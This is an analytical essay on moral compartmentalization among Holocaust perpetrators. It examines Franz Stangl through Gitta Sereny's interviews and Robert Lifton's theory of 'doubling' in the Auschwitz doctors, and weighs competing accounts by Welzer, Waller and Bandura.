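# Moral compartmentalization: doubling, ordinary perpetrators and whether goodness extends to a whole life

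## What does it mean to be decent in one part of life and complicit in another?

Moral compartmentalization means keeping the standards a person follows in one part of life from affecting how they act in another. Historians, psychologists and philosophers have studied it mainly through the people who carried out, organised or directly assisted the Holocaust. There is good evidence that some of these perpetrators were kind parents and conscientious colleagues in the rest of their lives. Their cases bear on the old ethical question of whether someone can be good in one sphere of life and take part in atrocity in another. A sphere is a part of life with its own people, roles and expectations, such as family, work or military service.

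### Franz Stangl

Franz Stangl was an Austrian weaver who became a policeman. From 1940 he worked at Hartheim, a castle near Linz where the Nazi "euthanasia" programme killed disabled people. In 1942 he commanded the Sobibor camp in occupied Poland, and from that September until August 1943 he commanded Treblinka. A Düsseldorf court sentenced him to life imprisonment in December 1970 for his share in the murder of 900,000 people at Treblinka.

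The journalist Gitta Sereny attended the trial and then spent about seventy hours talking with him in prison, in April and June 1971. These conversations became the core of her book *Into That Darkness* (1974). The Spanish edition, *En aquellas tinieblas* (2020), describes him as a quiet, courteous man whom the prison staff liked. To check his account, Sereny spent another eighteen months reading documents and interviewing his wife, his former SS subordinates and survivors of both camps.

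By every account Sereny collected, Stangl loved his family. He said that in the first years of his marriage all he wanted was to shut the door and be alone with his wife. Theresa Stangl was a devout Catholic who hated the Nazis, and in 1938 he told her that he had arranged to pass for an early member of the party. She called it a betrayal. He sobbed when he described that quarrel to Sereny more than thirty years later.

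In the summer of 1942 Theresa and their two daughters, aged six and four, came to stay with Stangl in Poland. Sereny's essay collection *The German Trauma* recounts that he found them rooms on an estate five kilometres from Sobibor. Survivors testified that he used to ride into the camp from there in a white riding habit. When a drunken junior officer told Theresa what happened at Sobibor, Stangl answered that he could not discuss a service matter and that, whatever was wrong, he had nothing to do with it. He then arranged for the family to go home.

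Stangl also had scruples at work. *Into That Darkness* (1974 edition, p. 169), as excerpted by the Center for Excellence in Preaching, tells of a Jewish man who had just got off the train at Treblinka. He complained to Stangl that a Lithuanian guard had taken his watch in exchange for a promise of water, then brought none. Stangl, who did not permit pilfering, lined the guards up and made them turn out their pockets. "What's right is right, isn't it?" he said to Sereny. He did not know what had become of the man, who was almost certainly dead by noon.

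Franz Stangl, the commandant of Treblinka, said that "the only way I could live was by compartmentalizing my thinking." He had learned at police school that a crime needs a subject, an object, an action and an intent. At Treblinka, he reasoned, the government was the subject, the Jews were the object and the gassing was the action. He concluded that he had committed no crime because intent, which he also called free will, was missing in his own case. The blog Desperado Philosophy reproduces the quotation, and the passage begins on page 189 of the 1995 German edition of Gitta Sereny's *Into That Darkness*.

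The sentence deserves some caution. Stangl and Sereny spoke German, so "compartmentalizing" is a translation. Stangl also had an appeal pending, and he spent the first morning reciting his trial defence. But the claim fits other things he told Sereny that did not help him. In *A Commandant's View*, an extract published by Facing History & Ourselves, he admits that "one did become used to it", that he came to see the victims as "cargo", and that he kept thoughts away with building projects by day and a large glass of brandy at night.

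### The camps, the doctors and the police

The SS, the Nazi party's elite force, built extermination camps to kill people on arrival. Sereny counts four: Chelmno, Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. Concentration camps held prisoners for punishment and forced labour, though huge numbers died there too. Auschwitz served both purposes. Treblinka needed hardly any housing. According to *The German Trauma*, 35 SS men and 120 Ukrainian guards ran it with about 1,000 prisoner-workers, and Stangl said it took two to three hours to "process" 5,000 people.

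The SS held "selections" at camps where it wanted labour. At Auschwitz, SS doctors stood beside the arriving trains and decided, usually at a glance, who looked fit to work. The rest, including nearly all the children and the old, went straight to the gas chambers. The same doctors supervised the gassings and picked out sick prisoners in the camp infirmaries for killing, and some also experimented on prisoners. Their case has drawn so much attention because they had trained to heal people.

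The Order Police were Germany's regular uniformed police, under the command of the SS leader Heinrich Himmler. During the war they sent battalions, some made up of middle-aged reservists, to the occupied east, where they guarded ghettos, loaded deportation trains and shot Jews in large numbers. The most famous of these, Reserve Police Battalion 101, had just under 500 men, who murdered about 38,000 people and deported another 45,000 to Treblinka, according to Harald Welzer's *Sinn, Mord und Moral* (2001).

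### What compartmentalization is not

Sereny asked Stangl whether the children at Treblinka had ever made him think of his own. He said he could not say they had, because he rarely saw the victims as individuals. This is a fairly pure case of compartmentalization, because he knew what a father owes a child but did not apply that knowledge at the camp.

Hypocrisy is one of three more familiar failings that resemble compartmentalization. A hypocrite professes a standard for show, like a camp officer who punishes guards for stealing while stealing himself. Someone who compartmentalizes needs no audience and may sincerely live by the standard in the part of life where they apply it.

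Self-deception means believing something false, or avoiding believing something true, because the truth would hurt. Theresa Stangl described her own self-deception when she said that her illogical thinking was how she "had to think" to preserve her family and her sanity (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to *Into That Darkness*), whereas her husband had no doubt about what the trains carried.

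A weak-willed person judges that he ought to follow a standard and then does something else. By his own account, Stangl's first weeks at Sobibor seem to fit this description. He and a colleague named Michel agreed that the gassings were a crime and talked for a long time about deserting, but they stayed. A compartmentalizer avoids acting against his own judgment because he does not ask himself whether he ought to follow the standard.

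People can combine compartmentalization with self-deception. Stangl said that thoughts did come and that he forced them away. Keeping the spheres of his life apart evidently took effort, and some of that effort looks a lot like self-deception.

### Four ways to read him

The evidence that Stangl was a divided man is thin. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave the idea of division its best-known form in his theory of "doubling", based on interviews with Nazi doctors. Sereny had already written that Stangl often showed clear signs of a dual personality. His face changed when an intolerable subject came up, and he slid from correct German into the dialect of his childhood when a question became difficult. But many people change how they speak under stress, and much about Stangl stayed the same in both parts of his life. He used *Strolch*, a policeman's half-affectionate word for a rogue, of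 Austrian crooks, Poles and Jews alike, and he was recognisably still the provincial detective from Linz when he searched the guards' pockets at Treblinka.

Stangl may also have been one person throughout, who changed by steps. In 1938 he claimed a Nazi past, truly or falsely, to protect himself. In 1939 he signed a paper declaring himself ready to break with the Church, which Sereny regards as decisive in his corruption. He then worked at the Hartheim euthanasia centre. Kurt Tegge, a prosecutor in Hamburg, told Sereny that the SS deliberately used the euthanasia killings as a training ground, giving men sickened by the work a second and a third chance to overcome their revulsion and moving those who still could not do it to other duties. Stangl himself said he should have killed himself in 1938, because that was where it all started.

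This account explains well how a man gets from a police station to Treblinka. It explains less well how he lived with his family in the house five kilometres from Sobibor. If his whole self had changed, we would expect him to have been a different man with his wife and daughters, and he seems not to have been. If he changed only at work, we still need to explain what kept the two spheres apart.

Welzer, a social psychologist, argues that Stangl had a single morality, a code of personal correctness that never covered the killing. He rejects the picture, which he attributes to Sereny, of an upright man whom the camps corrupted. As evidence, he cites Stangl's reaction to one part of the testimony against him. Stanislaw Szmajzner, a survivor of Sobibor, was fourteen when Stangl took a liking to him and brought him sausages on Friday evenings "for the Sabbath". At the trial this looked like a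 cruel joke about pork, and the suggestion that he had mocked a boy he liked troubled Stangl more than any other testimony.

Welzer and Sereny disagree most sharply over a prisoner named Blau, whom Stangl had made a cook. Blau came to Stangl one morning because his eighty-year-old father had arrived on the transport. Stangl said nothing could save a man of that age. Blau then asked if he could give his father a meal and take him to the "infirmary", where guards shot people, instead of to the gas chamber. Stangl let him, and in the afternoon Blau thanked him in tears. Stangl told this as a story about his own humanity. Sereny thought it the starkest example of a corrupted personality she had ever met. Welzer sees in it a man who could, and needed to, think well of himself within the norms of his time and place, rather than a sign of decay. He argues that this kind of morality helped Stangl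 to kill.

Welzer's reading accounts for more of the stories Stangl chose to tell than any other, and it explains why he told them with so little shame. It is weakest on Sobibor. When Sereny asked whether he had known, on the day he learned the camp's purpose, that what was being done there was wrong, he answered, "Yes, I knew, Michel knew." If his morality had simply left out the victims, he would not have known this. In their last conversation, he began by saying that his conscience was clear about what he himself had done, but after long silences he admitted that he shared the guilt. He died of heart failure nineteen hours later. When he said he had known at Sobibor, he may have been reading a later judgment back into 1942, but nothing in the interviews establishes that.

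The last and least charitable reading holds that the decency at home was never real goodness. Stangl loved his own wife and children, as most people do, and he gave their safety as a reason for staying at his post. Hannah Arendt saw a general danger in this kind of devotion. In a passage quoted in Comment's essay *The Zones of Our Interest*, she described the devoted family man "worried about nothing so much as his security", whom economic chaos turned into an "involuntary adventurer". Tegge's evidence makes Stangl's excuse look worse. The prosecutor knew of no case in which a man came to physical harm for refusing to take part in the killings, and quite a few had refused.

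There is also some reason to doubt how decent Stangl was in private. Erich Bauer, an SS man at Sobibor, later named him among those who attended orgies with two Jewish prisoners. Bauer was answering an accusation against himself, so his word is weak evidence. But most of the testimony to Stangl's devotion comes from Stangl and his relatives, who had their own reasons to portray him favorably.

It is too easy to dismiss anyone's kindness at home as unreal after they have done something terrible elsewhere. The dismissal is convincing only if it rests on an independent account of what real goodness requires. Some philosophers have such an account, holding that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all.

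### Global and domain-specific traits

A global character trait shows itself in every kind of situation where it is relevant. A woman whose honesty is global tells the truth to her husband and her customers, and does not cheat at cards. A domain-specific trait is reliable in one sphere but not in others. An accountant might never falsify a figure but lie to his wife every week. Similarly, Stangl would not tolerate the theft of one watch in a camp that took everything its victims owned.

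Whether a man like Stangl proves that global goodness does not exist depends on which reading of him is right. If he was divided, his kindness at home may have been a genuine trait confined to that part of his life. In that case domain-specific goodness is possible, even if it does little to protect anyone outside the domain. If he changed by steps, a person might have a global virtue at thirty and lose it by thirty-five, and the kindness his family saw afterwards might be partly habit.

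On Welzer's reading, the case is hardly evidence against global traits. Stangl's correctness was fairly consistent, and he applied it to Lithuanian guards and doomed prisoners alike. The problem was its content, which included rules about prisoners' watches but none against gassing the prisoners. If his decency at home was never goodness, then he is not an example of a good man who did evil, and his case does not challenge the belief that goodness must extend to a whole life.

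## What did Lifton say happened inside the Nazi doctors?

Lifton's theory of doubling explains how a man like Stangl might become divided. In *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), Lifton argued that each SS doctor at Auschwitz formed a second self that could live with the killing, while keeping his earlier self for his family, his friends and his idea of who he was.

### The interviews

Lifton had already studied Hiroshima and Vietnam War veterans when he began this research in late 1977. He did most of the interviews between September 1978 and April 1979, while living in Munich, and finished in early 1980. Lifton describes his central group as 28 doctors and one pharmacist who had been prominent in Nazi medicine. Only five of the doctors had worked in concentration camps, three of them in Auschwitz. Six others had some connection with the "euthanasia" killings. The rest had made policy, worked on racial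 theory, held senior medical posts or practised military medicine. He also talked to twelve other Nazi professionals, including lawyers, judges and architects, and to eighty former prisoners who had worked on the medical blocks at Auschwitz. More than half of these prisoners were doctors.

Paul Matussek, a Munich professor, wrote to the Nazi doctors on Lifton's behalf, describing a study of the "stresses and conflicts" of German physicians under National Socialism. In *Medicalized Killing in Auschwitz* (1982), an early article on the research, Lifton reports that about seventy percent agreed to talk. Most gave him at least four hours, and several gave him twenty to thirty. He taped the interviews and usually worked through an interpreter. Yale required him to get each doctor's informed consent, a rule that goes back to the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors.

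None of them really faced what he had done in moral terms. Many spoke about their past as though they had watched someone else live it. We would expect this if doubling is real, but we would also expect it from elderly men protecting their reputations. Two of them were on trial over their Nazi activities at the time.

The evidence on Auschwitz is thinner than the number of interviews suggests. Lifton wrote long studies of three Auschwitz doctors, but he met only one of them, Ernst B., whose surname he withheld. Eduard Wirths had killed himself in 1945, and Josef Mengele had fled to South America. For these two Lifton relied on letters, relatives, colleagues and above all the prisoners who had worked under them. Prisoners had little reason to flatter an SS doctor, so their testimony to his kindness is strong evidence. But they could only guess from his behavior what went on inside him.

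### The five characteristics of doubling

Lifton defines doubling as a division of the self into "two functioning wholes", so that one part of a person acts as if it were all of him. He calls the doctor's earlier, humane self the prior self, and the one formed in the camp the Auschwitz self. Lifton gives the process five characteristics.

First, the two selves are autonomous but connected. A doctor needed an Auschwitz self because he could not have functioned there by the standards he had brought with him. He needed his prior self so that he could go on thinking of himself as a humane physician, husband and father. But the new self grew out of the old one and used its training. Lifton compares this to *The Student of Prague*, a 1913 German film in which a student and champion fencer lets a magician take his mirror image in return for wealth. The student promises not to fight a duel with a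 rival, but his double fights it and kills the man, using the student's skill with a sword.

Second, doubling is inclusive, or "holistic". The Auschwitz self covered nearly everything a doctor did in the camp, from his work at the ramp and the gassings to joking with his secretary and complaining about his rivals. In the 1982 article, Lifton had listed nine mechanisms that helped the doctors to kill. For example, the doctors treated killing as a form of healing, talked only about technique, and felt sorry for themselves for having such an unpleasant job. One SS doctor told him that nobody in Auschwitz used the word "ethics". Lifton introduced doubling as the process that held all these mechanisms together.

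Third, Lifton linked doubling to life and death. Living among corpses, the doctor experienced his Auschwitz self as a way to survive psychologically, so he formed a "killing self" for what felt like his own healing. This is the most speculative part of the theory, and it depends on Lifton's wider view that people always struggle with images of death and a wish for symbolic immortality. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times found the theoretical chapters murky and prone to jargon, which seems fair for this part. The interviews support the simpler claim that newcomers were horrified and badly wanted the horror to stop.

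Fourth, doubling helps a person avoid guilt, because the second self does the "dirty work". Lifton thought the doctors still had consciences. He describes a "transfer of conscience" to the Auschwitz self, which had its own standards of good behaviour, such as duty, loyalty to the group and "improving" conditions in the camp. A doctor could meet these standards, feel he had behaved well, and spare his prior self any responsibility for the gas chambers. Stangl's search of the guards' pockets for one stolen watch looks like the same thing, although Welzer explains it without a second self.

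Fifth, doubling takes place largely outside awareness and significantly changes moral consciousness. The doctors did not decide to acquire another self, and at most noticed that selections had stopped bothering them. Ernst B. told Lifton that most of his colleagues found the work almost impossible at first and almost routine later.

### Knowing without calling it murder

Lifton uses the word "disavowal" for the way one part of the self repudiates another. An SS doctor rejected only the meaning of what he did. He knew that he was selecting people and that they would soon be dead, but he "did not interpret selections as murder".

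The doctor disavowed the killing on two levels, giving it another meaning in his Auschwitz self and disowning that self's actions in his prior self. Other meanings were easy to find. When Ella Lingens-Reiner, a prisoner doctor, pointed to the chimneys and asked the SS doctor Fritz Klein how he reconciled them with his Hippocratic oath, he replied that a doctor who respects life removes a gangrenous appendix, and that the Jew was the appendix in the body of mankind. Most SS doctors would not have gone so far and were more likely to tell themselves that they were on duty, or that they were sparing weak prisoners a worse death.

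This differs from the self-deception of Theresa Stangl, who avoided drawing conclusions about her husband's work, because an SS doctor at Auschwitz could hardly avoid drawing them. After a selection, a vehicle marked with a red cross took him, a medical orderly and the gas pellets to the gas chamber. The orderly put in the pellets while the doctor supervised. The doctor then waited some twenty minutes and pronounced the victims dead, in some cases after looking through a peephole. Theresa Stangl's husband disavowed the killing at Treblinka in a similar way when he worked through the police-school definition of a crime and found that one element was missing.

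### How doubling differs from splitting, numbing and multiple personality

Lifton thought existing psychiatric terms for a divided mind, such as "splitting" and "dissociation", did not fully explain the Nazi doctors' behavior. These terms usually mean that a person shuts off a piece of the self, which then stops responding to its surroundings or is at odds with the rest. Lifton thought this could describe how a doctor suppressed his feelings about murder. But he thought it could not explain how the doctor worked in the camp for a year or two, managed staff, kept up friendships and took pride in doing the job well, because all of that required a whole self.

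Psychic numbing, a term from Lifton's earlier work, means a reduced capacity or inclination to feel. The Auschwitz doctors were numb to their victims, and Ernst B. called this the key to what happened there. But numbness is only an absence of feeling, and Lifton wanted to explain what the doctors actively did, so he treated numbing as one of the Auschwitz self's skills.

In multiple personality, now called dissociative identity disorder, the selves tend to be unaware of each other or to see each other as alien. Psychiatrists thought the condition began in early childhood and lasted more or less indefinitely. An SS doctor, by contrast, formed his Auschwitz self as an adult, in a particular place, and remembered what he had done there.

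Lifton compared doubling with schizophrenia and multiple personality, using another writer's image of a damaged tree. In schizophrenia, the trunk crumbles down towards the roots. In multiple personality, a basically sound tree splits part of the way down. In doubling, the roots, trunk and larger branches are healthy, and the split comes higher up, between two branches. One branch grows foul bark and leaves, which lets the other grow normally, and the two can merge again if conditions change. Lifton therefore thought that healthy people could double, and he did not regard the doctors as mentally ill.

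### The first weeks at Auschwitz

Ernst B. arrived in the middle of 1943, so unprepared that he brought his wife. From an open car they saw starving people at work and guards everywhere, and she said it was no place for them. Bruno Weber, his superior and friend, told him to send her home and persuaded him to stay. In those first weeks Ernst B. thought he had seen a Jewish school friend, Simon Cohen, among the prisoners. He went looking for Cohen and had guilty dreams about him. Lifton thinks Ernst B. probably imagined the sighting, and treats it and the dreams as signs that he was resisting what he was about to become.

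In the evenings he drank at the officers' club, as nearly all the doctors did. New arrivals got drunk and called the gassings a filthy business. Nobody minded, because nobody expected them to do anything about it. Older colleagues had ready answers, and Lifton records several from Ernst B. If a newcomer asked how such things could be done, they asked him whether a prisoner was better off dying in filth or going to heaven in a cloud of gas. If he objected that selecting was no job for a doctor, they said that every army doctor has to select among the wounded. After about fourteen days the newcomer had said all he had to say and stopped raising the subject.

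Lifton thought the alcohol mattered a great deal. While drinking, doctors could voice their doubts without anyone, including themselves, having to take them seriously, and they befriended colleagues who already performed selections and could show them how to live with it. They also drank at the ramp. One doctor, Karl K., recalled that there were bottles for every selection, everyone drank toasts through the night, and the next day was ruined.

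At the first selection, most doctors had to overcome some inner "block", and Lifton compares the moment they did so to a baptism. A man who had done one or two selections had in effect pledged himself to stay numb, because anything he felt now would be about himself. The new pattern usually settled within two or three weeks. Spreading responsibility among so many people helped. The doctor could say that his superiors had assigned him to the ramp, that an orderly handled the gas, that the Führer had decided the matter, and that he himself had saved five or six people out of each group.

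Ernst B. even claimed that the prisoners' hunger troubled the doctors more than selections did. He said they saw starving prisoners every day, while the gas chambers were farther away and noticeable only by the smell. Lifton sees a little truth in this, but no more, because the doctors knew what selection meant and had to make an effort not to feel it.

### The doctor who refused and then gave in

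Hans Delmotte was an SS doctor in his mid-twenties from a family with high-level Nazi connections. He became nauseated at the first selection he attended, went back to his room drunk and did not come out the next morning. When he emerged, he said that he did not want to be in a slaughterhouse and that a doctor's task was to help people, not kill them. Lifton found no other SS doctor at Auschwitz who said this so clearly or so often. According to Hermann Langbein, a prisoner who was close to Wirths, Delmotte told his superiors to send him to the front or gas him too, because he could not perform selections.

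They did not punish him. The commandant, Arthur Liebehenschel, said that a man first had to get used to a new environment, and with Weber and probably Wirths he arranged what Lifton calls a "therapeutic program". He assigned Mengele to mentor Delmotte. Mengele told him that an SS man had to take part even if he thought the extermination wrong, and that it was more humane to select sick prisoners than to let them die slowly. Weber arranged for Delmotte's wife to live with him in the camp, a highly unusual privilege. Delmotte also got help with his dissertation from an eminent Jewish professor who was a prisoner and became something like a father to him.

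Within two weeks he was selecting. He continued until the selections stopped in the autumn of 1944, and he shot himself around the time American troops caught him.

Delmotte's story shows better than any other in the book how colleagues could wear down a man's resistance. They appealed to the same SS idealism that had made him refuse. However, most of the story comes from Ernst B., who was not a neutral witness, because Delmotte had been sent to perform selections in his place. Ernst B. said that the Jewish professor had done the most to persuade Delmotte and had even advised him to go ahead. Lifton suspects that Ernst B. exaggerated the professor's role, and gives more weight to Mengele and to Auschwitz itself. Lifton is also inconsistent about some dates, placing the pressure on Ernst B. to select both about six months after his arrival in mid-1943 and in the summer of 1944.

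### Ernst B., Mengele and Wirths

Lifton said that every Nazi doctor in Auschwitz doubled, but in different ways. Ernst B.'s doubling was limited. He worked at the Hygienic Institute, which was separate from the camp's medical department, and survivors praised him almost without exception. On his first visit to one laboratory, he locked the door so that no other SS man could see, introduced himself and shook hands with the prisoners.

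When Wirths, the chief doctor, pressed Ernst B. to perform selections, Ernst B. said he had watched for half an hour and had to vomit. Wirths told him this happened to everyone and would pass. Ernst B. took the night express to Berlin and told Joachim Mrugowsky, the head of the Institute, that he could not do it. Mrugowsky said he could not have done it either, because he had children himself, and settled the matter by telephone in a few minutes.

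Ernst B. pleaded that he was incapable of doing selections, not that they were wrong, and his refusal did not reduce the killing because Delmotte did them instead. Ernst B. also told Lifton that Mengele was the most decent colleague he had met in the camp, and he still had some sympathy for Nazi ideas more than thirty years later. Lifton took this as proof that some of Ernst B.'s Auschwitz self had survived. In the 1982 article, where he disguises the two men as "Dr. A" and "Dr. B", Lifton judges that Ernst B. felt more guilt towards Delmotte than towards the Jews who died at Auschwitz. This fits the transfer of conscience well, since by the camp's standards Ernst B. had wronged a colleague.

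Lifton thought Mengele's doubling was harmonious. Mengele was chief doctor of the camp where the SS held Roma families. He brought the children sweets and small toys and took them on outings, and they called him "Uncle Mengele". There is evidence that he opposed the decision to kill the camp's inhabitants. But when the SS gassed about four thousand of them on 1 August 1944, prisoner doctors saw him all over the camp, energetically getting people to the gas chamber. One of these doctors, Alexander O., called him "the double man" and said he had every human feeling but also, somewhere in him, a sealed cell of obedience.

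Lifton admits that Mengele adapted to Auschwitz so quickly that he may not have needed to double at all. Unlike most of the SS doctors, he was a true ideologue. Lifton answers that a man who befriended children so closely and then drove some of them to the gas chamber himself must have doubled. In ordinary times, Lifton adds, Mengele might have been, in a prisoner doctor's phrase, a "slightly sadistic German professor". The argument is weak because it infers a second self from the contrast that the second self is supposed to explain. Mengele is also an odd example of compartmentalization. His kindness and his killing took place in the same camp, sometimes with the same children and within the hour, so he cannot have relied on keeping two parts of his life separate.

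Wirths fits the idea of two spheres much better. A childhood friend who hated the Nazis remembered him as the most good-natured and softhearted of their circle. From Auschwitz he wrote his wife tender letters about the house he was preparing there for her and the children. He listed a hobbyhorse, a children's table and four matching chairs, and asked for a fence to go up soon because of the children. He protected many prisoners, and Langbein was devoted to him. He also insisted that doctors should control the selections, because he thought they would be more humane than other SS officers. He conducted experiments that killed some prisoners.

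Lifton calls Wirths's doubling both strong and conflicted, since neither self ever absorbed the other. His wife said that selections caused him pain, but Lifton finds that these conflicts never kept him from doing his job, and his superiors were entirely satisfied with him. For the camp's purposes, his doubling was the most successful of all, because his decency helped medical killing run smoothly. But his camp and family lives were not fully separate. In November 1944 he wrote to his wife with delight that SS men had won the Iron Cross for "bravery", which meant putting down a revolt by the prisoners who worked in the crematoria.

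After the war Wirths gave himself up to the British. A British officer remarked that he had now shaken hands with a man responsible for the deaths of four million people (historians now put the dead of Auschwitz at about 1.1 million). Wirths then killed himself. The prisoners who had known him disagreed about why. Langbein thought it was because he had a conscience. Jan W., a prisoner doctor who was grateful for his help but counted him among the mass murderers, thought he could not face the responsibility.

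### Responsibility in an atrocity-producing situation

Lifton called Auschwitz an "atrocity-producing situation", meaning one whose external structure leads the average person who enters it, in this case as part of the German authority, to commit atrocities or become associated with them. Doubling was the group norm there, and each newcomer sensed at once that he was expected to adapt. Men who weren't doctors doubled too. Rudolf Höss, the camp's first commandant, recalled that noncommissioned officers used to pour out their hearts to him about the selections and then go back to work. Lifton attributed the complaints to the prior self and the return to work to the Auschwitz self.

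Lifton wrote that doctors in this climate were "virtually certain to choose evil", but he also insisted that each of them was responsible for it, however little of the process they were aware of. These claims are hard to reconcile, because it is unclear what a particular doctor did wrong if almost anyone would have done the same, or when he chose if the process was unconscious.

Lifton's best answer is that the doctor chose to stay. Only someone who remained in Auschwitz needed an Auschwitz self, and Lifton thought most of the doctors could probably have arranged to leave if they had felt strongly enough. They were under real pressure, because the usual alternative was the eastern front, which late in the war often meant death. But the pressure fell well short of compulsion. Ernst B. got out of selections by making one train journey, and Delmotte, who openly refused, received sympathy and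 a mentor. This agrees with what the prosecutor Tegge told Sereny about men who refused to take part in the killings.

The daughter of one of the doctors once asked Lifton whether a good man could do bad things. According to The Christian Century, he answered, "Yes, but then he's no longer a good man." He evidently did not think a doctor remained good just because his prior self lived on at home.

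Lifton's theory explains this by holding that a doctor's affection for his family helped him to kill, because it let him go on seeing himself as humane. Wirths's wife wanted to leave Auschwitz when she saw what selections did to him, but a confidant told her that she had to be there if she wanted to save her husband. She stayed for a time, and he continued to perform selections. Weber seems to have had the same idea when he brought Delmotte's wife to the camp.

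### Prisoners, soldiers and physicists

Lifton thought the capacity for doubling was universal and could save lives. A soldier in combat may need it, as the prisoners of Auschwitz did. Eva C., a survivor, remembered watching desperately weak women on the sick block stretch out their arms and call for help. She felt embarrassed for them, since everyone was there to die. It struck her only later that they were the ones who had kept their sanity. She told Lifton that this experience helped her understand Mengele.

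Lifton was more worried about professionals. He suggested that medical students begin to double when they first have to deal with a corpse. Vietnam veterans told him they were especially angry at military chaplains and psychiatrists, who had helped soldiers sickened by the war get well enough to go on fighting. The chaplains and psychiatrists assumed that whatever a healer does must heal. A physicist who loves his family and hates violence may likewise form what Lifton calls a "nuclear-weapons self", which lets him build bombs and even argue for their use. He can believe that this part of him is humane because he is humane in the rest of his life.

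Lifton also saw doubling in Mafia bosses and death squad leaders, and "in some degree" in most people's lives. A process this common cannot explain on its own why some people commit mass murder and others do not. Lifton knew this, and he rejected the conclusion that "we are all Nazis". He argued that most people hold back from their murderous impulses, and that it takes an ideology to turn those impulses into mass killing. People need not believe all of the ideology. Most of the doctors he interviewed had believed only parts of it, such as that the Nazi movement would revive Germany or that there was a "Jewish problem" that required a solution.

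## Was there a second self, or one self that changed?

In Lifton's account, the doctor keeps his old self while a new one does the killing. The psychologist James Waller (1996), in *Perpetrators of the Holocaust*, argued that a perpetrator has only one self, and that taking part in atrocity alters it. In a divided-self account, a person creates a separate, dissociated self for evildoing. Waller preferred a unitary-self account, in which the pressures of a situation or an organisation fundamentally change the person's only self.

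Waller allowed that a divided self might describe how people first adapt to their own atrocities. Ernst B.'s first weeks at Auschwitz fit that description. He had guilty dreams about a Jewish school friend and spent his evenings drinking with men who performed selections. But Waller did not think division could explain prolonged killing.

Waller has since described one way the change happens, which he calls the "merger of role and person". In Salon's interview *Ordinary people, extraordinary evil*, he says that when we see a stranger behave in a certain way, we assume that he has beliefs to match, and that we do much the same with ourselves. A man who acts against his beliefs under orders can tell himself for a while that he is only doing it because someone is making him. Over time he stops distinguishing what he does from what he believes, and his beliefs move towards his behaviour. Waller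 adds that people who start killing for reasons other than ideology can acquire the ideology afterwards.

Hans Delmotte, the young doctor who called Auschwitz a slaughterhouse, refused to perform selections but later gave in and performed them. If Lifton is right, the self that refused survived behind a second self that carried out the selections. Waller's account implies that the earlier Delmotte gradually disappeared, because each selection gave him another reason to think that he was a man who performed selections, and eventually that a decent man could perform them.

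Lifton and Waller disagreed in particular about whether a divided self could explain a long routine of killing, which Waller thought it could not. Lifton proposed doubling as the explanation. He had rejected "splitting" because he thought such killing called for an explanation that drew on "the entire, functioning self".

The two accounts are also closer than they sound. Griffin's *The role of heroic doubling in terrorist radicalisation* quotes an interview with Harry Kreisler in which Lifton said that the two selves were of course "part of the same overall self". He thought that the Auschwitz self ran the doctor's daily life, and that the prior self came out only at odd moments and with family and friends outside the camp. In Mengele's case, he thought the Auschwitz self could readily absorb the prior one. If it did so completely, it is hard to see how Mengele would differ from a man whose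 only self had changed.

The remaining dispute is over what happened to the doctor's old standards. Waller's view implies that a doctor who had performed selections for a year and then went home on leave would judge them differently from before, while Lifton's implies that he would still have his old standards but avoid applying them.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura offered an explanation that involves neither a second self nor a deep change in the first. He argued that moral standards restrain behavior because people expect to condemn themselves for breaking them, and that people can switch off this self-condemnation while keeping the standards. He called this moral disengagement.

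Bandura described eight ways people can do harm without condemning themselves. They can give the act a worthy purpose (moral justification), give it a harmless name (euphemism), or compare it with something worse (favourable comparison). They can shift responsibility to an authority or spread it across a group. They can ignore or play down the consequences. They can see the victims as less than human, or blame them for what is happening to them.

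Waller, drawing on some of the same ideas, told Salon that killing was not really a moral problem for perpetrators because they had removed the victims from their "universe of moral obligation". His example is Fritz Klein's remark about the gangrenous appendix, which he misremembers as something a doctor said to Lifton. He also cites Stangl's explanation that humiliating people before killing them made the work easier for his men at Treblinka.

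Ernst B.'s defence of Mengele shows how well Bandura's list can fit a doctor's reasoning. When Lifton asked about Mengele's experiments on twins, Ernst B. offered a moral justification, saying that Mengele had done the type of scientific research that the camp made possible. He also made a favourable comparison, saying that children had little chance of surviving in Auschwitz anyway and that Mengele had made sure the twins were well fed. Lifton then asked whether extensive evidence that Mengele had sometimes sent one or both twins to the gas chamber would change his mind. Ernst B. set these consequences aside before seeing any such evidence, saying at once that it would not change his mind because the experiments were not cruel under the conditions of Auschwitz.

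However, Ernst B. was excusing a friend more than thirty years later, and an excuse that someone thinks of in 1979 cannot explain what anyone did in 1944. Delmotte's case is better evidence, because he heard Mengele's excuses, such as that selecting the sick was humane, before he began to select. But he had also received unusual favours, so nobody can say how much the excuses alone influenced him.

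Lifton could accept nearly all of this, since he saw doubling as what held such mechanisms together. But the mechanisms may not need a second self to hold them together. An SS doctor spent his days and evenings with colleagues who used the same excuses, which would make his outlook coherent enough. Disengagement also explains more simply how he could be kind at home. He was not harming his wife and children, so he had nothing to excuse and no need to switch to another self.

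Almost anything a perpetrator says in his defence will fit under one of the eight headings in Bandura's theory, so finding that the doctors made excuses is only weak support for it. Real support requires evidence that the excuses made the killing possible, and for Auschwitz there is little of that beyond Delmotte.

### Could any doctor have proved Lifton wrong?

In *The Psychology of Genocide*, the theoretical part of his book, Lifton insisted that "all of them doubled", and his account seems broad enough to include any doctor. His labels of limited, harmonious and conflicted doubling covered one man who avoided selections, another who seemed untroubled by them and a third who suffered throughout. He even took Wirths's suicide as a sign of how successful the doubling had been. A doctor could not refute the theory by denying that he had a second self, since in Lifton's account doubling happens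 largely outside awareness.

Lifton was equally flexible about what happened after the war. The two selves could merge again if conditions favoured it, or the Auschwitz self could stay active for decades, as he thought Mengele's had.

He used family life to explain opposite outcomes too. He suggested that Ernst B.'s frequent contact with his wife and children kept his prior self "reasonably intact", so that he did not need to double as much as the others. But Delmotte and Wirths both had their wives with them in the camp for a time, and both performed selections. Family contact may affect people differently, but then we cannot use it to predict who will refuse.

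Even Griffin, a historian of fascism who applies doubling to terrorists, concedes that the theory lacks scientific support. He says that Lifton coined an idiosyncratic concept that no classic theory in psychology or psychiatry sanctions, and did so in books for general readers, free from the demands of experimental rigour. Griffin calls his own extension of the concept speculative and untested. He also reports a complaint by the philosopher Frank Seeburger that Lifton blurs doubling with splitting. Seeburger thinks splitting serves to protect a powerless person, whereas doubling frees a powerful one to do harm. If, as Lifton thought, nearly everyone doubles to some degree, it is even harder to find a case without doubling.

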